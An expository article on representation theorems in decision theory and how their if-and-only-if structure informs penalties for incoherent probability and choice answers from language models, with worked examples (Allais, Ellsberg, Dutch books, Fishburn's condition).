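# Representation theorems as if-and-only-if results, and how they are used to build penalties for incoherent behaviour

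## What does a representation theorem say?

A representation theorem is a result in decision theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies choice and belief. It proves that a record of an agent's behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective could have produced it. The record might show how a customer ranks three drinks, or what a household bought at forty different sets of prices. The objective is a mathematical description of goals or beliefs that could lie behind the behaviour. It can be a utility function, which gives better options higher numbers, or a probability measure, which assigns degrees of belief to events in keeping with the laws of probability, or both.

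Economists have used such theorems since the 1940s to work out what their models of choice imply. More recently, in *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposed turning the rules into a penalty on incoherent answers from language models, the AI systems that generate text.

### Data, objectives and axioms

In his lecture slides *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Mark Dean says that a representation theorem consists of a data set, a model, and conditions on the data that are equivalent to the model. He explains that economists look for such a theorem when a model has parts that nobody can observe, of which utility is the standard example.

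The data are the record of stated probabilities or choices to which the theorem applies. They may be finite, like a year of supermarket receipts, or infinite, like a verdict on every pair of gambles anyone could describe. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) points out that every such theorem makes implicit assumptions about which data exist, as well as explicit assumptions about the patterns in them. A theorem that takes a complete ranking of all possible shopping baskets as its data assumes far more than the receipts contain. A ranking can also leave out information. If a customer picks tea on seven mornings out of ten and coffee on the other three, a ranking of the two drinks doesn't record those frequencies.

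The theorem also has to fix the class of objectives in advance. One class consists of all utility functions. A narrower class consists of objectives that combine a probability measure with a utility function for money. A record of investments may fit an objective in the first class but none in the second.

An axiom is a condition on the data alone, so a reader can check whether the data satisfy it. One example is "Anyone who ranks coffee above tea and tea above water ranks coffee above water." The claim "People choose whatever gives them the most pleasure" is not an axiom, because pleasure is not in the data.

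An objective rationalizes the data when an agent with that objective could have produced exactly those data. Whatever produced the data need not have the objective in mind, or have a mind at all, and the objective need not be a good one. For example, a customer's purchases can fit a utility function even if the customer has never thought about utility.

With this vocabulary the "if and only if" splits into two claims:

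- **Forward direction:** if an objective in the class rationalizes the data, then the axioms hold. The axioms are necessary.
- **Reverse direction:** if the axioms hold, then an objective in the class that rationalizes the data exists. The axioms are sufficient.

The reverse direction usually takes much more work to prove than the forward one. The forward proof starts with an objective and calculates what an agent pursuing it would do. The reverse proof has to construct an objective from nothing but data that satisfy the axioms. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, remark that authors often omit the forward half because it is trivial, while the reverse half is often quite difficult.

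### The smallest case, proved in full

One theorem is short enough to prove here in both directions. Suppose there is a finite set of options, and for every pair of options x and y we have data on whether the agent regards x as at least as good as y, written x ≽ y. The agent is indifferent between x and y if both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, and strictly prefers x if only x ≽ y holds.

There are two axioms:

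- **Completeness:** for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. (Taking x and y to be the same option, this makes every option at least as good as itself.)
- **Transitivity:** if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

The objectives are utility functions. A utility function u rationalizes the ranking when, for every pair of options x and y, u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ≽ y. The theorem is that a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive if and only if some utility function rationalizes it.

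For the forward direction, suppose u rationalizes the ranking. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the ranking is complete. If u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z), so the ranking is transitive.

For the reverse direction, suppose only that the ranking is complete and transitive. We can then build a utility function by counting. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. For a customer who ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, coffee is at least as good as all three drinks, so it gets 3. Tea is at least as good as itself and water, so it gets 2, and water gets 1.

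To see that the counts always work, consider any two options x and y.

1. Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, whatever y is at least as good as, x is at least as good as too. Every option that counts towards y's total therefore counts towards x's, and u(x) ≥ u(y).
2. Suppose instead that x ≽ y fails. By completeness y ≽ x, so by the reasoning in step 1 every option that counts towards x's total counts towards y's. But y counts towards its own total and not towards x's. So u(y) is larger than u(x) by at least one, and u(x) ≥ u(y) fails as well.

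Hence u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y, which completes the proof. This also works when there are ties. If the customer likes coffee and tea equally and prefers both to water, the counts are 3, 3 and 1.

Now suppose the customer strictly prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to coffee. No utility function rationalizes this cycle, because it would need u(coffee) > u(tea) > u(water) > u(coffee), which would make u(coffee) larger than itself. The counting recipe still gives each drink a utility of 2, because each is at least as good as itself and one other. But equal utilities describe a customer who is indifferent between the three drinks.

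Completeness matters in the same way. If the customer puts coffee first but has no view on tea versus water, the counts for coffee, tea and water are 3, 1 and 1. The equal counts represent indifference between tea and water, which the customer never expressed.

Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, proves the same result by adding the options one at a time. A new option that ties with an old one gets the same number. One that beats everything so far gets the highest number plus one, and one that loses to everything gets the lowest number minus one. Any other option gets the number halfway between those of the worst option above it and the best option below it. Both proofs show that a utility function exists and give a procedure for constructing one from the data. Both also require the set of options to be finite. Dean warns that the equivalence can fail for infinite sets. The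 counting argument breaks there because every count could be infinite.

Utilities of 50, 7 and −2 put the drinks in the same order as 3, 2 and 1, so they rationalize the same ranking. Many representation theorems therefore add a uniqueness claim, which states how much the objective can vary while still fitting the data. For example, Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* first proves that a utility function exists, then proves its uniqueness in a separate part.

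In machine learning, "representation" usually refers to the features or embeddings inside a neural network, the patterns of numbers into which the network converts its input. As Andrews notes, the word has an unrelated meaning in representation theorems. There, a probability measure or a utility function represents behaviour. A theorem of this kind applies to a language model's answers in the same way as to a shopper's receipts, without anyone examining the internal workings of the model or the shopper.

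### From Ramsey to Echenique and Saito

The first theorem of this family dates to 1926, when the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability". Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, reads the essay as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory of subjective probability at almost the same time. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices between lotteries with known odds, which the course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes as a simpler version of Ramsey's idea. Leonard Savage dropped the known odds in 1954. From axioms about preferences between actions with uncertain results, he derived both a utility function and a probability measure. Someone who maximizes subjective expected utility (SEU) chooses the action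 with the highest average utility, weighted by their own probabilities. Meanwhile, Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker had begun a separate line of work on what a consumer's purchases reveal. According to Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, Sydney Afriat was the first to find necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite set of purchases to fit utility maximization, in 1967. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, brought the two lines together. They observe that Savage had settled what SEU means for a preference relation, but that nobody knew what it meant for market behaviour. They found an axiom that a finite list of asset purchases satisfies if and only if the purchases fit SEU with a concave utility function, one for which an extra dollar never adds more utility than the dollar before it.

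The ranking theorem and its three descendants for finite data differ in every part:

| Theorem | Data | Objective | Axioms, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite ranking | A verdict on every pair of options | A utility function | Completeness and transitivity |
| De Finetti | Stated probabilities for finitely many events | A probability measure | No set of bets at those probabilities loses the agent money whatever happens |
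| Afriat | Bundles of goods bought at known prices | A utility function that rises with more goods | No cycle in what the purchases reveal to be preferred, if any step in it is strict |
| Echenique and Saito | Payoffs bought for each possible state of the world, at known prices | A probability measure and a concave utility function | A limit on certain products of price ratios |

### What economists want the theorems for

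A class of utility functions already determines which behaviour fits it, so a representation theorem adds no information for someone who can see every consequence of a formula. Dekel and Lipman argue that the theorem is useful because a formula's predictions are often hard to see. In their view, SEU predicts choices, and the arithmetic is part of the story economists tell about the theory. Some skeptics reject SEU because hardly anyone consciously multiplies utilities by probabilities before acting, but Dekel and Lipman reply that an implausible story can only lower one's confidence in the predictions, not refute them. Savage provided a list of properties of choices whose failure would refute the theory.

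Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work shows why a list of axioms is useful. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but the same people often prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No probability measure fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. Together, the choices violate an axiom that Savage called the sure-thing principle: if two bets pay the same when yellow comes up, what they pay on yellow should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg later admitted that he was "considerably surprised" to find that this was the axiom in question. Dekel and Lipman argue that without the axioms, economists would have had a puzzling example and no way to tell which general property of the theory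 it threatened.

Gilboa and colleagues trace this motive to early twentieth-century philosophy of science, when the logical positivists wanted theoretical terms to connect to observations and Karl Popper wanted theories to be open to refutation. "Utility" and "subjective probability" look suspect by those standards. A representation theorem gives them a meaning in terms of choices, and often a way to measure them.

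The other purpose is persuasion. Gilboa and colleagues note that telling people to maximize a function when love or grief is at stake can sound absurd, whereas most listeners will accept completeness and transitivity. The theorem shows that anyone who accepts the principles is committed to the formula. Between 1948 and 1951, Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz saw no reason to give expected utility a special status, and Savage won them over, largely by letter, with arguments from the axioms. One of those arguments derived a key axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern from the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's bets later called into question. The theorem can therefore also persuade people to reject the formula. Someone who thinks carefully about Ellsberg's urn and still wants to bet as his subjects did has a reason to reject the sure-thing principle, and therefore the formula.

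A representation theorem does not make a theory fit the facts any better. If 78% of the people in a survey make choices consistent with utility maximization, then 78% make choices consistent with the equivalent axioms. Gilboa and colleagues use this example to question what the theorems are for. They think axioms help most where the evidence cannot settle the matter, because a theory is too new to test, or hard to test, or because every available theory is known to fail somewhere. The last case is common. Gilboa and colleagues recall that the psychologist Amos Tversky claimed he could devise an experiment to refute any axiom. Prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Tversky published with Daniel Kahneman in 1979, had only a sketch of an axiomatization, but became one of the most cited ideas in economics because of its predictions.

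## Why does a penalty need the reverse direction?

Suppose an engineer wants to train a language model to stop giving incoherent answers. The engineer needs a penalty, a number computed from the answers that is zero when they are coherent and grows with the violation. Whether a zero can be trusted depends on how three sets of data line up:

- **R**, the rationalizable data: everything that an agent with some objective in the class could have produced.
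- **A**, the data that satisfy the axioms.
- **Z**, the penalty's zero set: all the data to which the penalty assigns zero.

The forward direction of a representation theorem shows that R is a subset of A, and the reverse direction shows that A is a subset of R, so together they show that the two sets are equal. Neither direction involves Z, so the designer of the penalty has to show separately that Z equals A. That step is easy to get wrong. In February 2026 Andrews wrote that a common penalty for inconsistent purchases is zero exactly when some utility function rationalizes them, and the August version of the paper corrects that claim.

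If Z equals A, the forward direction ensures that data are never penalised when some objective fits them, and the reverse direction ensures that data with zero penalty fit some objective. A gap in the reverse direction is especially awkward in training, because a penalty that has reached zero no longer corrects the model, even if the model's answers still fit no objective.

### A penalty that stops too early

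Ann, Ben and Cal are running for one seat, and a model gives each of them a 0.5 chance of winning. At most one can win, so coherent probabilities sum to at most 1, but these sum to 1.5.

Suppose a penalty checks only pairs of candidates, adding up any amount by which a pair's probabilities sum to more than 1. The forward direction holds because every probability measure passes this check. The reverse direction fails because the three answers get a penalty of zero, even though no probability measure fits all of them. Each pair sums to exactly 1, and any two of the answers make sense by themselves, since Ann and Ben, for example, could be the only serious contenders in a close race.

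A bettor can make money from this. If the model's 0.5 is taken as a price, a ticket that pays $1 if a named candidate wins sells for 50 cents. The bettor sells the model a third of a ticket on each of the three candidates, for a total of 3 × ⅓ × $0.50 = $0.50. At most one candidate wins, so the bettor pays out at most a third of a dollar. The profit is at least ½ − ⅓ = ⅙ of a dollar, whoever wins, on a total stake of one ticket.

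No other set of bets guarantees a larger profit for the same total stake. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a linear program to find the arbitrage profit, the largest profit per unit of total stake that a bettor can guarantee. They show that this profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. Here the nearest coherent answer is ⅓ for each candidate, which changes each probability by ⅙. Any smaller change would leave the sum above 1.

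The pairwise penalty misses larger arbitrage profits as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates at 0.5 each, every pair still passes, and the arbitrage profit rises to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Checking groups of three would catch both examples, but four candidates at ⅓ each would pass every such check and still give a bettor a sure profit of ⅓ − ¼ = 1/12.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, states the general result that checks on at most k propositions at a time establish only that each small group of answers is coherent by itself. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. This is consistent with Andrews's statement that the linear program runs in polynomial time, because the two statements measure size differently. Andrews counts the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish, and twenty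 logically unrelated yes-or-no events distinguish 2²⁰ of them, more than a million. An exhaustive check therefore takes little computation when the designer keeps the number of outcomes small, but can take a great deal otherwise.

One more question can sometimes expose the problem. Suppose we also ask the model for the probability that Ann or Ben wins. The answer must be 1 to agree with the separate answers for Ann and Ben, but at most 0.5 to agree with the answer for Cal. Any reply therefore fails a check on two or three answers. Small checks can work well if the questions include the right combinations of events.

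### A penalty that punishes too much

Consumer spending illustrates the opposite fault. A consumer who spends a fixed share *a* of their budget on coffee and the rest on milk, whatever the prices, behaves exactly like someone maximizing the utility function xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, where x and y are the amounts of coffee and milk. So a designer might take constant shares as the axiom and penalize any variation in them. The reverse direction holds, because a utility function rationalizes every record with constant shares, but the forward direction fails, because a consumer can maximize a utility function without keeping shares constant.

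Suppose three consumers each have $12 to spend per shopping trip. On the first trip, coffee and milk both cost $1 a unit. On the second, coffee rises to $2.

| Utility function | Coffee and milk, first trip | Coffee and milk, second trip | Share spent on coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 6 and 6 | 3 and 6 | ½, then ½ |
| The smaller of x and y | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | ½, then ⅔ |
| √x + √y | 6 and 6 | 2 and 8 | ½, then ⅓ |

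The second consumer always takes coffee and milk in equal amounts, so coffee's share of spending rises when its price rises. The third readily switches to milk, so coffee's share falls. All three consumers get the most utility their budget allows and satisfy Afriat's axiom, which forbids cycles in the preferences that purchases reveal. The constant-shares penalty still penalizes the second and third because their shares change.

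Training a model on this penalty would remove inconsistency, but it would also push the model towards one narrow family of utility functions. The designer may have wanted only consistent choices, with no view about how readily anyone should switch from coffee to milk.

### Andrews's argument

Andrews proposes generating synthetic problems, such as a set of related events or a series of budgets, collecting the model's responses, and computing a penalty from them. The penalty can be reported as a score or added to the training objective. Because the designer builds the problems, the designer knows the prices and the logical relations between the events in advance.

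In the February version, which focuses on training, Andrews argues that a trainer who wants behaviour to fit some objective "need not specify what that objective is". It is enough to drive the violations towards zero, because the theorem then guarantees that some objective rationalizes the behaviour. The trainer also needs no labels (outside information about which answers are right). The trainer can check forecasts about the next decade for coherence today, but must wait for the outcomes to check calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often events happen.

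The August version gives evaluation as much prominence and adds a stronger claim. If a model passes, no further test of the same data can reject it on rationality grounds. Suppose the model gives Ann, Ben and Cal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These are coherent, with 0.1 left over for the possibility that none of them wins. The three answers can't break any other law of probability, because such a law holds for every probability measure, including the one that produced these numbers. A critic can still ask a fourth question, which would add to the data, or object that Ann has little chance of winning, which is a complaint about accuracy.

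This is one answer to the doubt that Gilboa and colleagues raise about theorems that are "no more than equivalence results". The equivalence itself is useful to someone designing a penalty because it shows that the list of axioms is complete. Repeating the pairwise check above could not show this, however many times it was run.

### Selected checks and general consistency

Most work on the coherence of language models has tested particular properties. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark of ten such checks, each covering two to four related questions. For example, one check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1, and another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same answer. The checks do not need labels.

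All ten conditions are necessary for coherence, but passing some of them can mean very little. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several. Checking each condition shows that this forecaster passes seven of the ten. One of the three it fails is the rule that the probability of "P or Q" equals the probability of P plus the probability of "Q but not P", since 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5.

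They also tried to repair a forecaster one check at a time. Their program queries GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for the probabilities of an event and its negation, then adjusts them to sum to 1. The most thorough version applies this repair to its own output, four levels deep. On questions generated from news articles, failures of the negation check fell from 43% to 9%. But fixing this one necessary condition made the answers less coherent overall. The average violation across all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046, and failures of the check on "P and Q" rose from 20% to 65%.

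But when the same program instead adjusted each forecast four times using a related question, the average violation fell to 0.017. The rule it applied was that the probability of P must equal the average of its probabilities given Q and given not-Q, weighted by the probabilities of Q and not-Q. So knowing that a property is necessary doesn't tell us whether repairing it alone will help or hurt. The program also only adjusts answers after the model has given them, so the experiment is at most a hint about what training on one check would do.

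Andrews and Sarkar check a fixed set of events exhaustively by computing one arbitrage profit from all the answers together. This profit is zero only if the whole set of answers is coherent. It depends on the choice of events, and adding events can raise it but never lower it. An exhaustive check of three events may therefore miss incoherence that a selected check involving a fourth would find.

Three of the benchmark's ten checks also use conditional forecasts, such as the chance of Q if P happens, which a theorem about plain events doesn't cover. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the simplest conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error across the models tested, the highest of the ten, compared with 0.60 for the negation check. The number of forecasters was small, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Even so, discarding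 the selected checks because they are incomplete could mean losing useful information about accuracy.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader proposal. It argues that many faults of language models appear only when one compares responses to related inputs. For instance, a model might change its answer to a factual question when the user expresses an opinion. The designer writes a consistency function that scores a group of responses together, then imposes it during training as a hard constraint or as a penalty with an adjustable weight. A third method pulls the model towards the nearest distribution of responses that satisfies the consistency requirement.

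Andrews regards his penalties as instances of this programme. He thinks the theorems add to it by showing which conditions to impose and by guaranteeing that an objective exists when the violations reach zero. Consistency functions don't carry that guarantee in general. For example, the pairwise check on Ann, Ben and Cal would be a legitimate consistency function without it. On the other hand, the programme covers many requirements with no obvious representation theorem, such as the requirement that a model's explanation of its own behaviour match what it does.

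Pres and colleagues warn that a model might satisfy a consistency function in a useless way, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. The reverse direction does not rule this out, since coherent beliefs can still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Pres and colleagues therefore suggest training for consistency jointly with objectives that reward helpfulness, or limiting how far this training can move the model from its earlier behaviour. Andrews also calls other training signals essential.

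### Which claims depend on the reverse direction?

A penalty doesn't need the reverse direction to work without labels, because axioms are conditions on the data alone. The pairwise check also works without labels. The guarantee that rationalizable behaviour goes unpunished doesn't depend on the reverse direction either, since it comes from the forward direction and a correct zero set.

The claim that the trainer need not name an objective depends only partly on the reverse direction, because anyone can penalize violations of a necessary condition without naming one. The reverse direction guarantees that an objective exists once the violations are gone. Without that guarantee, training could remove every violation and still end with three candidates at 0.5 each.

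The claim that no further test of rationality can reject a model that satisfies the axioms is equivalent to the reverse direction. Checking whether some objective rationalizes the data is itself such a test, so if the claim holds, some objective must rationalize the data of any model that satisfies the axioms, which is the reverse direction.

All of this applies to a penalty of exactly zero, but training may only bring the penalty close to zero. For stated probabilities, the distance result covers this case. An arbitrage profit of 0.002 means that some probability measure lies within 0.002 of every answer. A representation theorem doesn't provide such a guarantee by itself, because it doesn't cover data that nearly satisfy the axioms.

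A designer can also build a penalty without starting from axioms, by measuring how far the data are from the nearest data that some objective rationalizes. Rationalizable data are at distance zero, so the forward direction is automatic. The reverse direction is almost automatic, but data that are not rationalizable can also be at distance zero if they lie on the edge of the rationalizable set. The difficulty is searching through the objectives. A linear program can do this for probabilities over a modest number of outcomes. For purchases, the designer would have to search through every possible utility function, but Afriat's theorem helps here too, by showing that it is enough to look for two numbers per purchase.

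## Can the textbook axioms be checked on a finite set of choices?

The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage both assume a preference between every pair of options, including options that nobody has asked about. A language model's answers to a hundred questions include only a small fraction of these preferences. With so few choices, all the textbook axioms may hold even though no objective fits the choices, or one may fail even though an objective does fit. Andrews therefore builds his penalties on theorems about finite data.

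### The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and of Savage

A lottery gives each of a finite list of prizes a known probability. Lotteries can be mixed: αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that leads to p with probability α and to r otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences between all lotteries over the prizes, where p ≻ q means that the agent strictly prefers p to q:

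- **Completeness and transitivity**, as in the ranking theorem.
- **Continuity:** if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q, where both mixtures give p and r a positive chance.
- **Independence:** if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility at the known odds. Even two prizes allow infinitely many lotteries, so no record of actual choices is complete.

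The options in Savage's theorem are acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, gives the example of a bread distributor who must order before knowing whether it will rain. Ordering 700 loaves earns $21 in any weather. Ordering 800 earns $19 in rain and $24 otherwise, and ordering 900 earns $17 or $26.50. Savage has seven axioms, which in outline are:

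1. Preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
2. The sure-thing principle: consequences that two acts share don't affect the choice between them.
3. Learning that an event has occurred doesn't change which consequences the agent prefers.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. Choices between bets therefore show which event the agent considers more likely.
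5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
6. If event A is less likely than event B, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so unlikely that adding it to A still leaves A less likely than B.
7. A technical condition extends the result to infinitely many consequences.

The data must again cover every act, including acts that nobody could perform. The distributor's example has two states and five levels of profit, which makes 25 acts. The distributor can choose only three of them. The other 22 include an act that earns $26.50 in the rain and $17 in dry weather.

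### Two choices that no expected utility fits

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that still troubles expected utility theory. The usual version has these lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed million. The same people often choose D over C because the chances of winning are about equal and D's prize is much larger.

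No utility function fits both choices. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of the three prizes, choosing A over B requires u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅. Choosing D over C requires 0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.89u₀ + 0.11u₁, which simplifies to the opposite inequality.

Yet the two choices violate none of the axioms. The agent ranked both pairs, and the pairs have no lottery in common, so there is no cycle. Continuity applies only to three lotteries ranked in order of preference, and the agent never ranked more than two together. Independence applies only if one pair results from mixing the other pair with a common lottery r. The mixtures αA + (1 − α)r and αB + (1 − α)r differ by only α times as much as A and B do. But C differs from D exactly as A differs from B, with a 0.01 lower chance of nothing, a 0.11 higher chance of $1 million and a 0.10 lower chance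 of $5 million. No α below 1 fits, so independence holds vacuously because it never applies.

The conflict involves a lottery, G, that was not among the options offered. G pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. B is then an 11% chance of G and an 89% chance of $1 million, while A is the same mixture with $1 million in place of G. Likewise, D is an 11% chance of G and an 89% chance of nothing, while C has $1 million in place of G. Suppose we ask the agent to choose between $1 million for certain and G. Every possible answer exposes a violation. If the agent takes the million, independence requires C over D. If the agent takes G, independence requires B over A. If the agent is indifferent, the full set of axioms requires indifference between A and B and between C and D.

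Lim and Strzalecki (2026) point out in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that a program that checked each axiom on the original two choices would find no violations. A program that also checked everything the axioms imply would be much harder to write, because it would have to consider a continuum of unobserved lotteries like G.

According to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and finds widespread violations. A violation shows that no expected utility fits the answers, but a pass on a finite list of questions would show much less.

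### Strong independence and Fishburn's condition

Lim and Strzalecki replace the independence axiom with a condition on differences between lotteries. The expected utility of p minus that of q depends only on p − q, the list of differences in probability for each prize. Their axiom, strong independence, says that if p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some λ > 0, and p₁ ≻ q₁, then p₂ ≻ q₂. In Allais's example C − D = A − B, so λ is 1 and anyone who chooses A over B must also choose C over D. The two observed choices, A over B and D over C, are therefore enough to show a violation.

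Comparing choices two at a time is still not enough. Suppose a customer chooses coffee over tea, coffee over water, and a coin toss between tea and water over coffee. No two of these choices have parallel differences, and there is no cycle. But if coffee has more utility than tea and more than water, it also has more than their average, which is the expected utility of the coin toss. So no expected utility function fits all three choices.

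The version for k choices rules this out. It requires pₖ ≻ qₖ whenever pₖ − qₖ is a sum of non-negative multiples of the differences p − q in k − 1 other choices and the agent preferred p to q in each of those. Here coffee minus the coin toss equals half of (coffee − tea) plus half of (coffee − water), so the customer should choose coffee over the coin toss. Transitivity is a special case, because coffee − water is the sum of (coffee − tea) and (tea − water).

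Lim and Strzalecki prove that n choices fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the n-choice version. If there are m prizes and m is less than n, the m-choice version is enough. With three prizes, for example, it is enough to check groups of three choices, even if the data contain a thousand.

The economist Peter Fishburn had found an equivalent condition in 1975. For each choice, subtract the rejected lottery from the chosen one. Fishburn's condition is that zero lies outside the convex hull of these differences, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. With the prizes in the order $0, $1 million, $5 million, the Allais choices give:

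- A − B = (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10)
- D − C = (0.01, −0.11, 0.10)

The two differences average to (0, 0, 0), so the condition fails. For the customer who likes surprises, a weighted average with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ on the three choices is also zero. If the agent in Allais's example had chosen C instead of D, both differences would be (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10), and no weighted average of them would be zero. Utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05 fit those choices, since 0.11 × 1 is larger than 0.10 × 1.05.

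In the forward direction, if a utility function fits, every difference has positive expected utility, and so does every weighted average of the differences. Zero has an expected utility of zero, so it cannot be one of these averages. The reverse direction uses a separation theorem from geometry, as does one proof of de Finetti's theorem.

Both conditions treat choosing A over B as a strict preference for A. If the choice showed only that A was at least as good as B, a constant utility function would fit any data.

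Strong independence and Fishburn's condition are equivalent, but strong independence takes far more computation to check. Checking it directly on n choices means going through 2ⁿn! arrangements of the data, which is about 3.7 billion for ten choices. Checking Fishburn's condition takes one linear program. Searching directly for a utility function also takes one linear program, and Lim and Strzalecki conclude that on finite data it is easier to test expected utility itself than its axioms. The axioms still help people see what the theory forbids. The designer also has to choose the questions carefully, because Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the lotteries' prizes are drawn at random, any answers will almost surely fit expected utility.

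### When answers vary

A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which creates another problem for the ordinary independence axiom. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between an 80% chance of 4 units of money and 3 units for certain, and 20% took the gamble. When they offered a 20% chance of 4 units or a 25% chance of 3, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4. Each option in the second pair is the matching option in the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so under independence the two percentages should be the same.

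But random error alone could make them differ. For someone whose utility equals the money, the first gamble is better than its alternative by 0.20 and the second by only 0.05. Random errors will therefore reverse the second choice more often, even if the person otherwise maximizes expected utility.

Lim and Strzalecki suggest replacing the first gamble with a 20% chance of 4, a 75% chance of 3 and a 5% chance of nothing. Its advantage over a certain 3 is then also 0.05. The probabilities of the gamble and its alternative now differ by the same amounts in both pairs, so an expected utility maximizer with independent random errors would take the gamble equally often in both, whatever the utility function. If the rates still differ by more than sampling error, this kind of noise can't explain it. Allais's original lotteries already have this property.

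### Axioms that an expected utility maximizer can fail

Savage's axioms also have the opposite fault. Suppose the bread distributor thinks rain has a 40% chance and cares only about expected profit. The expected profit is $21 for 700 loaves, 0.4 × $19 + 0.6 × $24 = $22 for 800, and 0.4 × $17 + 0.6 × $26.50 = $22.70 for 900. The distributor orders 900, as SEU requires.

This distributor fails axiom 6. The impossible event is less likely than rain, so the axiom requires a division of the states into events that are each less likely than rain. But there are only two states, and any event that contains dry weather has a probability of at least 60%. The same argument works for any finite number of states if we compare the impossible event with the least likely state that has a positive probability. A penalty for failing axiom 6 would therefore apply to every SEU maximizer whose world has finitely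 many states.

Suppes calls axioms 5 and 6 structure axioms, in contrast to axioms of rationality. One of his tests is whether an axiom follows from the existence of the numerical representation, that is, whether the forward direction holds for it. Axiom 5 fails this test because someone who assigns the same utility to everything maximizes expected utility but is indifferent between all acts.

Savage's theorem is still correct. With finitely many consequences, his first six axioms are equivalent to SEU with a nonconstant utility function and a probability measure under which any event of positive probability can be split into less likely parts. The bread distributor's probabilities don't meet that last condition, so a designer who wants to allow every SEU maximizer needs a different theorem.

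Savage defended axiom 6 by imagining a coin that the agent believes to be fair for any finite sequence of flips. Ten flips divide each kind of weather into 1,024 equally likely parts, and more flips divide it further. Suppes replies that a patient deciding whether to have major surgery gains nothing by thinking about coin flips, and that rationality doesn't require anyone to enlarge the list of possibilities. Someone who writes questions for a language model can easily add a coin, but since the writer decides whether to include it, the model's answers shouldn't be penalized when it is missing.

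### Which axioms can finite data refute?

A program that treats rain and dry weather as the only states will report that the distributor fails axiom 6. If the program allows for states that nobody has recorded, it can never report a failure, because a finer division might always exist. Continuity has the same problem, because even if no mixture in the data is better than q, there may be one outside the data.

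In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) define the empirical content of a theory as what remains after weakening it just enough that finite data could refute every remaining claim. They prove that axioms that each rule out a finite pattern of observations capture exactly this content. Transitivity can take this form, since it rules out an agent regarding x as at least as good as y, and y as at least as good as z, but not x as at least as good as z. Strong independence can too, since it rules out choosing p₁ over q₁ and q₂ over p₂ when the differences p₁ − q₁ and p₂ − q₂ are parallel.

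Axioms that require something to exist don't have this form. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, use Popper's example of swans. One swan of another colour refutes "all swans are white", but refuting "there exists a black swan" requires checking every swan in the universe.

However, a finite record of choices can't refute every axiom that applies to all options. Completeness requires an agent to rank every pair of options, but a record that lists only choices can't refute it, because a missing comparison may just mean that nobody asked. If the record can also include "I have no view", an agent would violate completeness by giving that answer both when asked whether A is at least as good as B and when asked whether B is at least as good as A. So before penalizing incompleteness, a designer has to decide whether a model's refusal to rank two options counts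 as an observation or as missing data.

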